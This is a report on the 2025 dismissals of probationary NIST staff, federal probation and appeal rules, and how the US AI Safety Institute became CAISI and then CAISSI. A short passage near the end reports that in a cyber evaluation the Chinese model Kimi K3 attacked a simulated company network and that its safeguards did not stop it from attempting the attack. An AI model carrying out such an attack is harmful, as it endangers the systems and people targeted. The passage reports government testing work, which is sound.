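# The 2025 dismissals of probationary staff at NIST and the career risk of jobs at the US AI Safety Institute

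## The institute and the rules for dismissing new federal staff

The US AI Safety Institute was the federal government's body for testing advanced AI systems. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was about to dismiss about 500 recent hires, and many observers expected the institute to close as a result. It survived and still exists under another name. Its staff's risk of dismissal, then and since, depends largely on the rules for dismissing new federal employees.

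President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute days later at Britain's AI Safety Summit. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) describes its task as developing guidelines for safe AI and evaluating new models. Companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta signed up in early 2024 to help with the guidelines, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The institute published draft guidance for developers and formed NIST's taskforce on national security testing, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency. President Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office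 in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute.

The institute was small and very new. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, a machine-written reference page, lists its budget as $10 million. That would pay for a few dozen specialists at most, at the salaries of roughly $120,000 to $200,000 that the institute has since advertised. NIST as a whole had about 3,400 employees. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was still filling out the institute's leadership in April 2024, when she appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, along with four others. By early 2025 virtually all of the staff were probationary employees, according to *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

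### Who is on probation, and for how long

Most federal civilian jobs belong either to the competitive service, which hires through open competition, or to the excepted service, which hires outside those procedures. The White House's *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, an executive order of April 24, 2025, sets the present rules for new employees. Those in the competitive service serve a probationary period of one year. Those in the excepted service serve a trial period, which lasts one year for veterans with hiring preference and two years for everyone else.

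Long-serving staff can be on probation too. An employee who transfers or is promoted before finishing probation must finish it in the new post. Someone who takes a new appointment gets credit for earlier federal work only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work, with no break longer than 30 days. A specialist with ten years at another department may therefore have to start probation again. First-time supervisors serve a separate probation in that role.

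Since 1987, NIST's personnel system has allowed a longer probation, of up to three years, for staff in the Scientific and Engineering career path (coded "ZP"). It does so because one year is often too short to judge research results, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2012).

Two rulings by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for federal personnel cases, had weakened NIST's three-year probation. In 1999 and 2002 the court held that the civil service statute gave employees full appeal rights once they either finished probation or completed a set period of continuous service, which is one year in the competitive service. A NIST scientist in the second year of probation could therefore claim the same protection as established staff. In 2012 NIST removed the second option for ZP staff by waiving the statutory wording behind it. It also waived, for ZP staff, the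 much narrower appeal right that other federal probationers had.

It is unclear whether NIST's three-year probationary period still applies under the 2025 order. The order sets a one-year limit unless a statute provides otherwise, and the three-year period appears in a personnel plan authorized by a 1986 statute, not in the statute itself. Recent notices for institute jobs mention a one-year trial period. The three-year rule still matters for the 2025 dismissals because it was in force when NIST was choosing whom to dismiss.

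### Dismissal and appeal

An agency can remove an established employee only for a reason connected with the efficiency of the service. It must ordinarily give 30 days' written notice with its reasons, allow at least seven days for an answer, and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An administrative judge hears the case, the three-member board reviews it, and either side can then appeal to the Federal Circuit.

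Probationary employees never had most of the protections of established staff. Until April 2025, an agency could dismiss them only for performance or conduct, and those who completed probation automatically gained established status, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order on “Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service”*. The agency had to give its reasons in writing, but it could dismiss them immediately.

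The 2025 order reversed the default, so a probationer's employment now ends on the last day of the probationary period unless the agency certifies in writing, within the preceding 30 days, that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The employee bears the burden of showing this. The agency has "sole and exclusive discretion" and may weigh its own needs and organizational goals as well as performance and conduct. A good scientist can therefore lose the job because the agency doesn't want the program. Officials should, where practicable, meet the employee at least 60 days before the period ends. An agency that dismisses someone earlier must give written notice of the effective date, but the order sets no minimum notice period. If the agency forgets to certify someone, its head may ask for reinstatement within 30 days, but the employee may not. The certification requirement took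 effect 90 days after the order, in late July 2025, well after the NIST dismissals.

Appeal rights have changed twice since then. Under the old regulations, a probationer could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board by claiming discrimination based on party politics or marital status, and could obtain documents from the agency and possibly a hearing. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, abolished those regulations on June 24, 2025 without public comment, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *OPM Proposed Rule on Probationer Appeals* (2026). Probationers then had no right of appeal for more than a year, by OPM's own account. NIST's scientists lost no rights in this change, because NIST had waived that appeal for them in 2012.

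A replacement, OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026), took effect on September 2, 2026. OPM now decides these appeals itself. Employees can again appeal on the grounds of party politics or marital status, or on the procedural ground that the agency dismissed them over matters from before their appointment without following the required steps. The employee has 30 days to file and bears the burden of proof. Employees cannot demand evidence from the agency through discovery, but the agency must hand over its full record of the case. OPM (2026) promised agencies an initial decision within 60 days of its review in probation cases, usually on the written record. A successful appellant can get the job back with back pay. Claims of race or sex discrimination and complaints about retaliation against whistleblowers still go elsewhere.

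One concern is whether OPM can decide appeals independently. It bars its adjudicators from contact with officials involved in a dismissal. But Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that a district court found OPM had wrongfully fired about 25,000 probationary employees in early 2025, and that the government was still contesting the finding in August 2026. An employee dismissed in a similar purge would now appeal to the same office that ordered it.

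OPM limits the new appeal to four groups. The main one is competitive-service staff with less than a year of continuous service. Under that wording, a NIST scientist in the second or third year of an extended probation would have neither this appeal nor the full appeal.

### Permanent and term posts at the institute

A permanent appointment in the competitive service has no end date. It starts as "career-conditional" and becomes "career" after three years of continuous service. Once probation is over, the agency has to show cause for a dismissal or carry out a reduction in force, the formal layoff procedure, which abolishes posts and ranks the people in them. A term appointment has a fixed end date, normally no more than four years after it starts. A term employee who has finished the trial year has similar protection until that date, and the Department of Commerce's layoff handbook (2025)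 covers both term and permanent staff. When the term expires, the job ends, and the agency does not need a reason.

The institute has advertised both term jobs and apparently permanent ones. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) sought an engineer for the team assessing the most advanced models. It was published in February 2026, when the institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and allowed for extension "up to four years without further competition", which is the standard language of a term appointment. A NIST notice for a specialist in biological AI models had the same clause, and both notices mentioned a "trial period". NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*, from May 2026, mentioned a "probationary period" instead and had no time limit, so that post was probably permanent.

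All three notices used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. This speeds up entry into the competitive service but does not in itself weaken an employee's protection afterward. None of the notices indicates an excepted-service job. NIST does hire some scientists into the excepted service, since its 2012 rule covers them. Under the general rules, such hires would have a longer trial period and, except for certain veterans, could not appeal to OPM.

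In the two term notices, NIST also warned applicants that their employment would end after the trial year without written certification, and it copied the four considerations almost word for word from the 2025 order. Read strictly, the order covers probation in the competitive service and trial periods in the excepted service, so it does not cover a term employee's trial year in the competitive service. NIST applied the order's test anyway, as a condition of the job. For the same reason, these employees seem to fall outside OPM's new appeal, which mainly covers people on probation as the order defines it.

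Government Executive (2026) reported in July that a further OPM rule gives recent performance reviews more weight than length of service in layoffs. That should help capable newcomers somewhat. Layoff appeals now also go to OPM if the notice was issued since its new rule took effect.

### Weaker protection for policy posts

Some career employees now lack job protection even after they finish probation. Under a rule in force since March 9, 2026, OPM treats a new category of "policy-influencing" career posts, called Schedule Policy/Career, as at-will employment. Employees in these posts keep their career status but lose both the procedures that protect established staff from dismissal and the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The White House's June 3 order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), moved the first posts into the category. The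 order affected about 8,000 employees, 97 percent of them at or above the top grade of the general pay scale, according to Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

At NIST, the White House listed only policy advisers, under four position descriptions, and no scientists or engineers. The list does not show whether any of the advisers work at the institute. A technical hire there is outside the category for now, but scientific jobs can also be moved into it. Bednar found epidemiologists and physicians among the posts moved at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He expects more transfers because the administration first estimated 50,000, and he thinks it started small to improve its chances in pending lawsuits. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that OPM maintains the rule forbids political loyalty tests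 and the use of the category for mass layoffs.

The administration has also claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, allows it to remove career staff regardless of these procedures. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in Manhattan, rejected that argument, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*. Established staff outside the new category therefore still have substantial statutory protection.

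### Why a new body was so exposed

On the first day of the second Trump administration, OPM sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing probationary employees. OPM later added a paragraph to the memo stating that it was not directing them to do so. Probationary employees were the easiest to remove, but an agency that fires them as a group is selecting people by date of hire, with little regard to what they do.

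In an old agency, dismissing probationary staff removes a small share of employees from many offices. The 500 dismissals reported in February 2025 would have been about 15 percent of NIST. But the institute was so new that no one had held a job there for more than about 15 months. Under a one-year rule, everyone who had joined since February 2024 was still on probation. Under NIST's three-year rule, a scientist hired on the day the institute opened could have remained on probation until November 2026. The people most likely to be safe were those who had moved from elsewhere in NIST after completing probation.

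Probationary employees are easy to dismiss, but most of those at the 11 agencies covered by *Federal Workforce* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, stayed in 2025. About 19 percent left, compared with 15 percent of all employees, and over two-thirds of the probationers who left did so voluntarily. But these averages come from large departments, where experienced colleagues can take over the work, and the institute had few experienced staff. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* also described the institute as existing within NIST only "on a temporary basis", and no act of Congress required NIST to refill the institute's posts.

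## The NIST dismissals of 2025

The emails OPM sent after its memo of January 20, 2025 were closer to orders than the memo itself, which read like a suggestion. The emails came out in a lawsuit, and Judge William Alsup described them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). OPM wanted a list of every probationary employee by January 24, and later asked for updates as often as daily. On February 12 it told agencies to carry out their dismissals by the end of the next day. It then moved the deadline to Monday, February 17, for dismissing everyone they had not identified as "mission-critical". An agency that wanted to keep someone had to explain why. OPM also supplied a template letter that gave performance as the reason for every dismissal, and told agencies they could use it even if the employee had never had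 a poor review.

Some agencies got exemptions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, had 20 probationary employees. Its chair told OPM in January that the board would keep them all, and wrote again in February that nearly all were working on recent disasters. An OPM adviser replied that it was "fine to exempt them". The Justice Department kept all of its more than 10,000 probationers. Neither agency cited any individual's performance in its request.

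NIST had not dismissed its probationary staff when the February 17 deadline passed. The Senate confirmed Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary on February 18, and the first reports about NIST appeared on February 19.

### The February reports

On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers. They also included staff who carried out the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing. NIST would lose 57 percent of those handling the subsidies and 67 percent of those working on research. Axios gave no figure for the AI Safety Institute but described it as "gutted", apparently because so many of its staff were on probation.

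Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more careful. It put the number at up to roughly 500 and reported that some employees had already received verbal notice, but some of its sources said that officials had not made a final decision on the scope. It reported only that staff at the institute "could also face cuts".

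Coverage soon became less cautious, and by the next day Fortune (2025) was calling the institute "effectively done for". A follow-up by Axios (2025) left open whether the administration was targeting the institute for its work or whether its staff were just the easiest to fire. There was some reason to suspect targeting. Vice President Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's staff had not been invited. But the administration was also dismissing probationary employees across the government, including at agencies that had nothing to do with AI.

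### The March dismissals

At the start of March, it was still unclear whether the NIST layoffs would go ahead, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025). On March 3, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 of NIST's probationary employees. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) both reported this number from unnamed sources and counted 42 CHIPS staff among the 73.

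| | Forecast, February 19 | Outcome, March 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 497 | 73 |
| Share of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff | about 15% | about 2% |
| CHIPS staff | 57% of subsidy staff, 67% of research staff | 42 people |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 74 | no figure reported |
| AI Safety Institute | "gutted", no figure given | no dismissals reported |

The forecast was nearly seven times the outcome. The CHIPS offices were affected most, but reports of their losses conflict. One dismissed employee said that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had lost their jobs that day. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) repeats Reuters figures that are hard to reconcile with this claim. By those figures, the office that handled the subsidies had 140 employees, and 60 of them left within a week. If 57 percent of that office had gone, as Axios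 forecast, it would have lost about 80 people. Instead, 42 were dismissed across all the CHIPS offices. If both counts are right, at least 18 of the 60 left in some other way, probably by resigning. The government's deferred resignation program was already affecting NIST at the time.

### The institute's own staff

No source reports that anyone at the institute was dismissed on March 3, and three pieces of evidence suggest that no one, or almost no one, was.

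Axios reported that the cut included no technical staff. It isn't clear whether this refers to all 73 people or only to the 42 in the CHIPS offices, whom the article mentions just before. If it refers to all 73, none of the institute's engineers or scientists were dismissed in this cut. But no published account identifies the jobs of the other 31 people, so they could have included someone in an administrative or policy role at the institute.

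Three days after the dismissals, Dean Ball wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that a purge of probationary staff would have been an "existential threat" to the institute, but the threat "did not come to fruition". He gave no staff count.

Rob Reich (2025) gave a fuller account in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk published on March 11. Reich, a political philosopher, was on loan from Stanford to the institute from April 2024 until January 17, 2025. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, the vast majority of the people hired under Biden still worked there, and that the director and a few others had left voluntarily. He knew of no deliberate decision to cut the institute, but he worried that blunt cuts to probationary staff might "unintentionally disembowel" it. His account is good evidence but not conclusive, because he had already left the institute and may have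 given the talk some time before it was published.

It is also unknown whether anyone asked OPM to exempt the institute. The examples in Alsup's ruling come from other agencies, and neither the press reports nor the later accounts mention a request from NIST or Commerce. A request would have had a fair chance, since the institute tested AI models for their potential to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OPM had accepted public safety as a reason for an exemption at the transportation board.

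### Why the cut shrank

Axios reported that some employees of the CHIPS offices stayed because the government was still paying out money to companies. No other reason was reported, so the other explanations are guesses.

The most likely explanation is that no one ever decided to dismiss 497 people. OPM had required every agency to list all its probationary employees, and such an exact figure looks like the length of NIST's list. This would fit Bloomberg's report that the scope of the dismissals was still undecided. Axios may have reported the number of people NIST could easily dismiss as the number it was going to dismiss.

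The Commerce Department also kept most of its probationary employees. It dismissed 791 of about 9,000, according to CBS News, or roughly 9 percent. NIST dismissed 73 of the 497 on the reported list, or about 15 percent. On these figures, NIST dismissed a somewhat larger share than the rest of the department, but both rates were low enough that the AI Safety Institute's survival needs no special explanation.

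The courts may have made officials more cautious. In late February Alsup ruled provisionally that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. His ruling named six agencies, but not NIST or the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research. Yet the foundation was already reinstating 84 of its 86 dismissed probationers on the day of the NIST dismissals, as Axios' *National Science Foundation is reinstating fired probationary employees* (2025) reported. OPM revised its memo the following day. Still, if Commerce was worried about the ruling, it is odd that it went ahead with 73 dismissals.

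Lobbying could have played a part too. House Democrats wrote to Lutnick immediately after his confirmation, asking him to protect employees whose work was necessary for public safety and national security, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Committee Leaders Demand Commerce Secretary Lutnick Protect Employees From Musk’s Mindless DOGE*. There is no sign of how he responded. The best-known industry letter can't have influenced the decision, because it went out on March 10, a week after the dismissals.

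### The arguments over the cuts

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a good argument against dismissing AI staff in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), published on the day of the first reports. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, set aside whether cutting probationary staff made sense in other departments. He argued that the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently arrived from the private sector. Cutting staff by date of hire would therefore remove most of the government's expertise on the subject and save very little money. He asked officials to make exceptions for these experts.

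In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Kevin Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas law school, pointed out that the federal government was already short of AI specialists. The Biden administration had hired 250 through a recruitment drive by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 in the following year. Frazier argued that dismissals would shrink this group and discourage others from applying, since federal jobs would no longer look secure. He also expected states to regulate AI more if federal expertise declined, which would frustrate the Trump administration's own aims.

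Frazier overstated the number of AI experts at risk by treating all 500 threatened employees as AI experts when he compared them with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. The threatened employees, 497 in all, came from across NIST, and many worked on semiconductor subsidies. The institute's few dozen specialists would have been less than a tenth of the total. His point about recruitment does not depend on the number and holds even though most of the dismissals never happened.

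The administration publicly justified the cuts as a way to shrink the government. When the National Science Foundation fired 168 people on February 18, its spokesperson said it was complying with Trump's executive order to reduce the federal workforce in the name of efficiency, according to Michigan Public's *National Science Foundation fires roughly 10% of its workforce* (2025). NIST did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. A policy disagreement was also behind the cuts at Commerce. Lutnick had told senators he would review Biden's semiconductor and AI programs. In the week of the dismissals, Trump vowed to dismantle the CHIPS Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025). That may help explain why CHIPS staff made up more than half of the 73.

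Frazier argued that dismissing NIST's technical staff removes skills without changing policy, because NIST carries out policies that others set. He was responding to an argument supporters might have made, that removing cautious officials would speed up AI progress. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Biden, similarly told Axios that an administration that wants a new policy still needs capable nonpartisan staff to carry it out. Neither argument was tested at the institute, but both seem right to the extent that its work was measurement.

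Ball's defense of the institute was probably more persuasive to Republicans because he shared many of their complaints. He thought the Biden administration had made "AI safety" a partisan issue by stretching the term to cover bias and misinformation. But the institute's staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. They had no regulatory powers, and they already had testing agreements with leading companies. Ball argued that if the government closed the institute, it would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere, and he wanted the institute's budget increased. Like Reich, he regarded the danger to AI staff as an unintended result of the purge.

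Eight technology and advocacy groups, including TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, also objected. In a March 10 letter, they warned Lutnick that cuts could hamper American leadership in AI and reminded him that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

By April the main fear had shifted to formal layoffs. In a letter to Lutnick, 22 members of Congress wrote that Commerce was looking to cut up to 20 percent of its staff (Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney, *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues*, 2025). They cited a report that NIST planned to eliminate its entire Atomic Spectroscopy Group, which maintains a widely used database on the light that atoms emit and absorb.

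### Reinstatement and second dismissal

Ten days after the NIST dismissals, courts in California and Maryland ordered agencies to reinstate the probationary staff they had fired. The Maryland order covered NIST, according to AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025). A group of states had brought the Maryland suit, arguing that the firings were mass layoffs and that agencies had not given the required notice.

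Commerce complied on March 17 by putting dismissed employees on paid leave instead of bringing them back to work. It had dismissed 791 people through March 3 and reinstated 27 soon afterward, and it placed the other 764 on leave, according to News From The States. The count includes the day of the NIST dismissals, so it almost certainly covers the 73 people dismissed there. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Agencies Say They Fired 25,000 New Staff Under Trump* reported that Commerce's acting general counsel, John Guenther, warned the employees that the department might restore their original dismissal dates if the government won in court.

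The Supreme Court paused the California order in early April, and the federal appeals court in Richmond paused the Maryland one on April 9. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the appeals judges thought that the lower court probably lacked jurisdiction and that the government was unlikely to recover the wages it was paying. Dismissed employees were "largely back where they started", in the words of Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025).

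Within a day, on April 10, Commerce again dismissed probationary employees at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), its weather and ocean agency, and backdated the dismissals to February 27. PEER (2025), a group that represents public employees, protested that some of them had completed their probation in the meantime. *Commerce refires probationary employees as court order lifts* (2025), a report from The Hill reposted by QOSHE, described second dismissals at both Commerce and NOAA.

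No report on this second round mentions NIST by name. The 73 NIST employees probably lost their jobs again, because they had depended on the same court order and Commerce had been treating all its dismissed probationary staff alike. But some may have been among the 27 people Commerce took back early, and Commerce may have made other exceptions.

### The ruling against OPM

On September 12, 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM's directive was unlawful because OPM had taken over the power to hire and fire agency staff, which Congress had given to each agency. The directive was also arbitrary, because agencies had dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month, supposedly for performance, and the evidence before the court contained no mention of a performance problem among them.

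The government had argued that OPM only gave guidance and that agencies made their own decisions. It cited a December 2023 memo, issued under Biden, that encouraged managers to use probation. Alsup replied that the earlier memo had set no deadline for dismissals, required no daily lists and supplied no ready-made reason for firing people. The government also pointed out that the Justice Department had kept all its probationers. Alsup thought this showed that agencies had not made their own decisions, since the department had needed OPM's permission.

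The judge told the agencies covered by his order to correct the dismissed employees' personnel files and to send each person a letter stating that the dismissal was not for personal performance. He also barred these agencies from backdating a second dismissal to the date of the first, as Commerce had done at NOAA. He did not order reinstatement, because the Supreme Court had signaled that it would overturn such an order, many employees had found other work, and some of their posts no longer existed. It is unclear whether NIST's former employees received letters.

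The ruling gives new staff limited protection. It bars OPM from ordering dismissals at other agencies, but an agency may still dismiss probationary staff if it makes the decision itself, follows the law and does not use OPM's template. NIST could therefore make the same cut again on its own initiative.

Alsup acknowledged that the government could appeal his ruling and might win. The Maryland case closed on September 9, 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Maryland v. United States Department of Agriculture*. Commerce's former probationers also filed a joint appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board. They asked to represent 762 people the department had identified in the Maryland case, according to the Department of Commerce's *Response to Appellants 12 16 2025 Amended Motion for Class Certification* (2026). That appeal was still open in March 2026, a year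 after the dismissals, when the department filed its *Response to 03 03 2026 Order Requiring Status Update* (2026).

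## What became of the institute and its jobs

The 2025 dismissals affected almost none of the institute's staff. The institute has since changed considerably, though its technical work has changed less. It has been renamed twice, has had several directors, and has largely stopped publishing its findings. Some of its senior officials now reportedly answer to the White House.

### Two new names

In late May 2025 the administration was planning to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The name officially announced on June 3 left out the word "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards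 and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The department gave CAISI six tasks, most of which continued existing work. Staff would still write guidelines, test companies' models under voluntary agreements and coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The emphasis on voluntary standards changed little in practice.

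The institute came to cover a narrower range of risks. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had said in 2024 that its vision centered on reducing the risks of AI models. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that she also wanted to focus on watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real content. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its tasks do not include watermarking or work on the danger that people could lose control of an AI system, although the words "such as" leave room for the latter. The new focus probably suited most of the existing staff, given the concerns Ball had described.

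Foreign AI became a much larger part of the work. CAISI was to compare American and rival systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and search them for backdoors and other covert malicious behavior. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI further assignments. Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, put their number at 17. One was to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

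The institute's international role almost reversed. Under Kelly, it had talked with allied governments about creating a level playing field for companies. CAISI was meant to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. By March 2026, NIST (2026) put the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, first among CAISI's focus areas, ahead of competition with China and the security of American systems. Still, the trade publication FedScoop wrote in June 2025 that the institute's primary role was "more or less the same", which has proved correct for its testing work.

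On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. CAISI was therefore renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and there is no sign that the new name changed anyone's duties.

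CAISI continued testing models throughout, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI expanded its voluntary testing with American companies in May 2026. It now had agreements with Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI, which had stayed out in 2024. The Commerce Department removed a section about these agreements from its website that May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). But two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing the most advanced models and doing research, as it had under Biden.

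### Directors and staff

Kelly, the director whose voluntary exit Reich mentioned, left in February 2025, weeks before the NIST dismissals.

Later directors did not last long. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, and he was out within days. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

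The Commerce Department's account is milder. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in "a different direction".

These accounts conflict on whether Burns had really started the job. The department didn't say why he lost it, so its account doesn't contradict the Post's explanation, which fits the administration's hostility to Anthropic at the time. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic, so the episode also suggests that Commerce had not cleared its choice with the White House.

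Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in April and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*), but in April the department's spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited reports in a letter that the White House had ousted Fall as well (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Axios and MeriTalk both reported a resignation.

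Arvind Raman, who became NIST's director on June 30, then also became the institute's acting director. In July, Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) investigation of the institute.

The institute still has staff despite the turnover in its leadership. The AP mentioned departures but gave no number. Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer reported that many people rated the institute's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

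In December 2025 NIST also invited AI researchers, software engineers, biologists and specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity to express interest in working with CAISI. They could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or collaborate through nonprofits. CAISI had offices in San Francisco and Washington. Smith reported in March 2026 that the invitation was still open. NIST has not announced how many people it hired through this invitation or its individual job notices.

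There is no reliable public headcount. Transformer reported only that the institute's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had more than three times as many staff. IFP, a think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the $15 million CAISI had in fiscal 2026 would pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computing. Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies could add to that number.

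### The order to stop publishing

On June 2, 2026, Trump gave other agencies the lead in testing AI models for hacking ability. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a classified testing process. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but the order gives CAISI no role of its own.

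A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. CAISI would probably keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

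Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, also criticized the pause. In a June 26 letter published by his office (2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role, but he argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

Two more assessments did appear in July. CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 8 and released the results on July 17. It found that GLM-5.2, when released, was probably the most capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model about six months older.

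The second assessment covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, 2026, with an update on August 12. The testers gave the model a simulated company network to attack. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

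So the June order did not immediately end all publication. Both July assessments concern Chinese models, so officials may have meant the pause to cover only American ones, or they may have allowed exceptions. No official has confirmed either explanation.

CAISI also seems to have narrowed what it published. In August, Khanna complained that it no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though the AI Action Plan required it to study both. The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only the model's abilities, safeguards and security, which fits Khanna's complaint. By November, the AP was reporting that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Late that month, NIST's page for the institute still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

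### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the institute.

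The AP described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said people at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. No one has published the names of the three officials, and it is unclear whether they have formally changed jobs.

Critics worry that the White House will politicize decisions on issues like cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that it will alter or mute the institute's findings to please technology companies. They have good reason to worry, because Cairncross, who helped issue the publication order, would now supervise the three officials. But the available reports contain no accusation that the White House has changed a test result.

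Others told the AP that working closer to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps more money. It had lacked influence before. The institute had apparently done tests only days before the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but Transformer found that these tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

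The argument about influence is plausible, though it does not depend on keeping the findings secret. There is no sign yet of the extra money.

### The budget

IFP, which wants a larger institute, compares these annual figures:

| Amount | What it represents |
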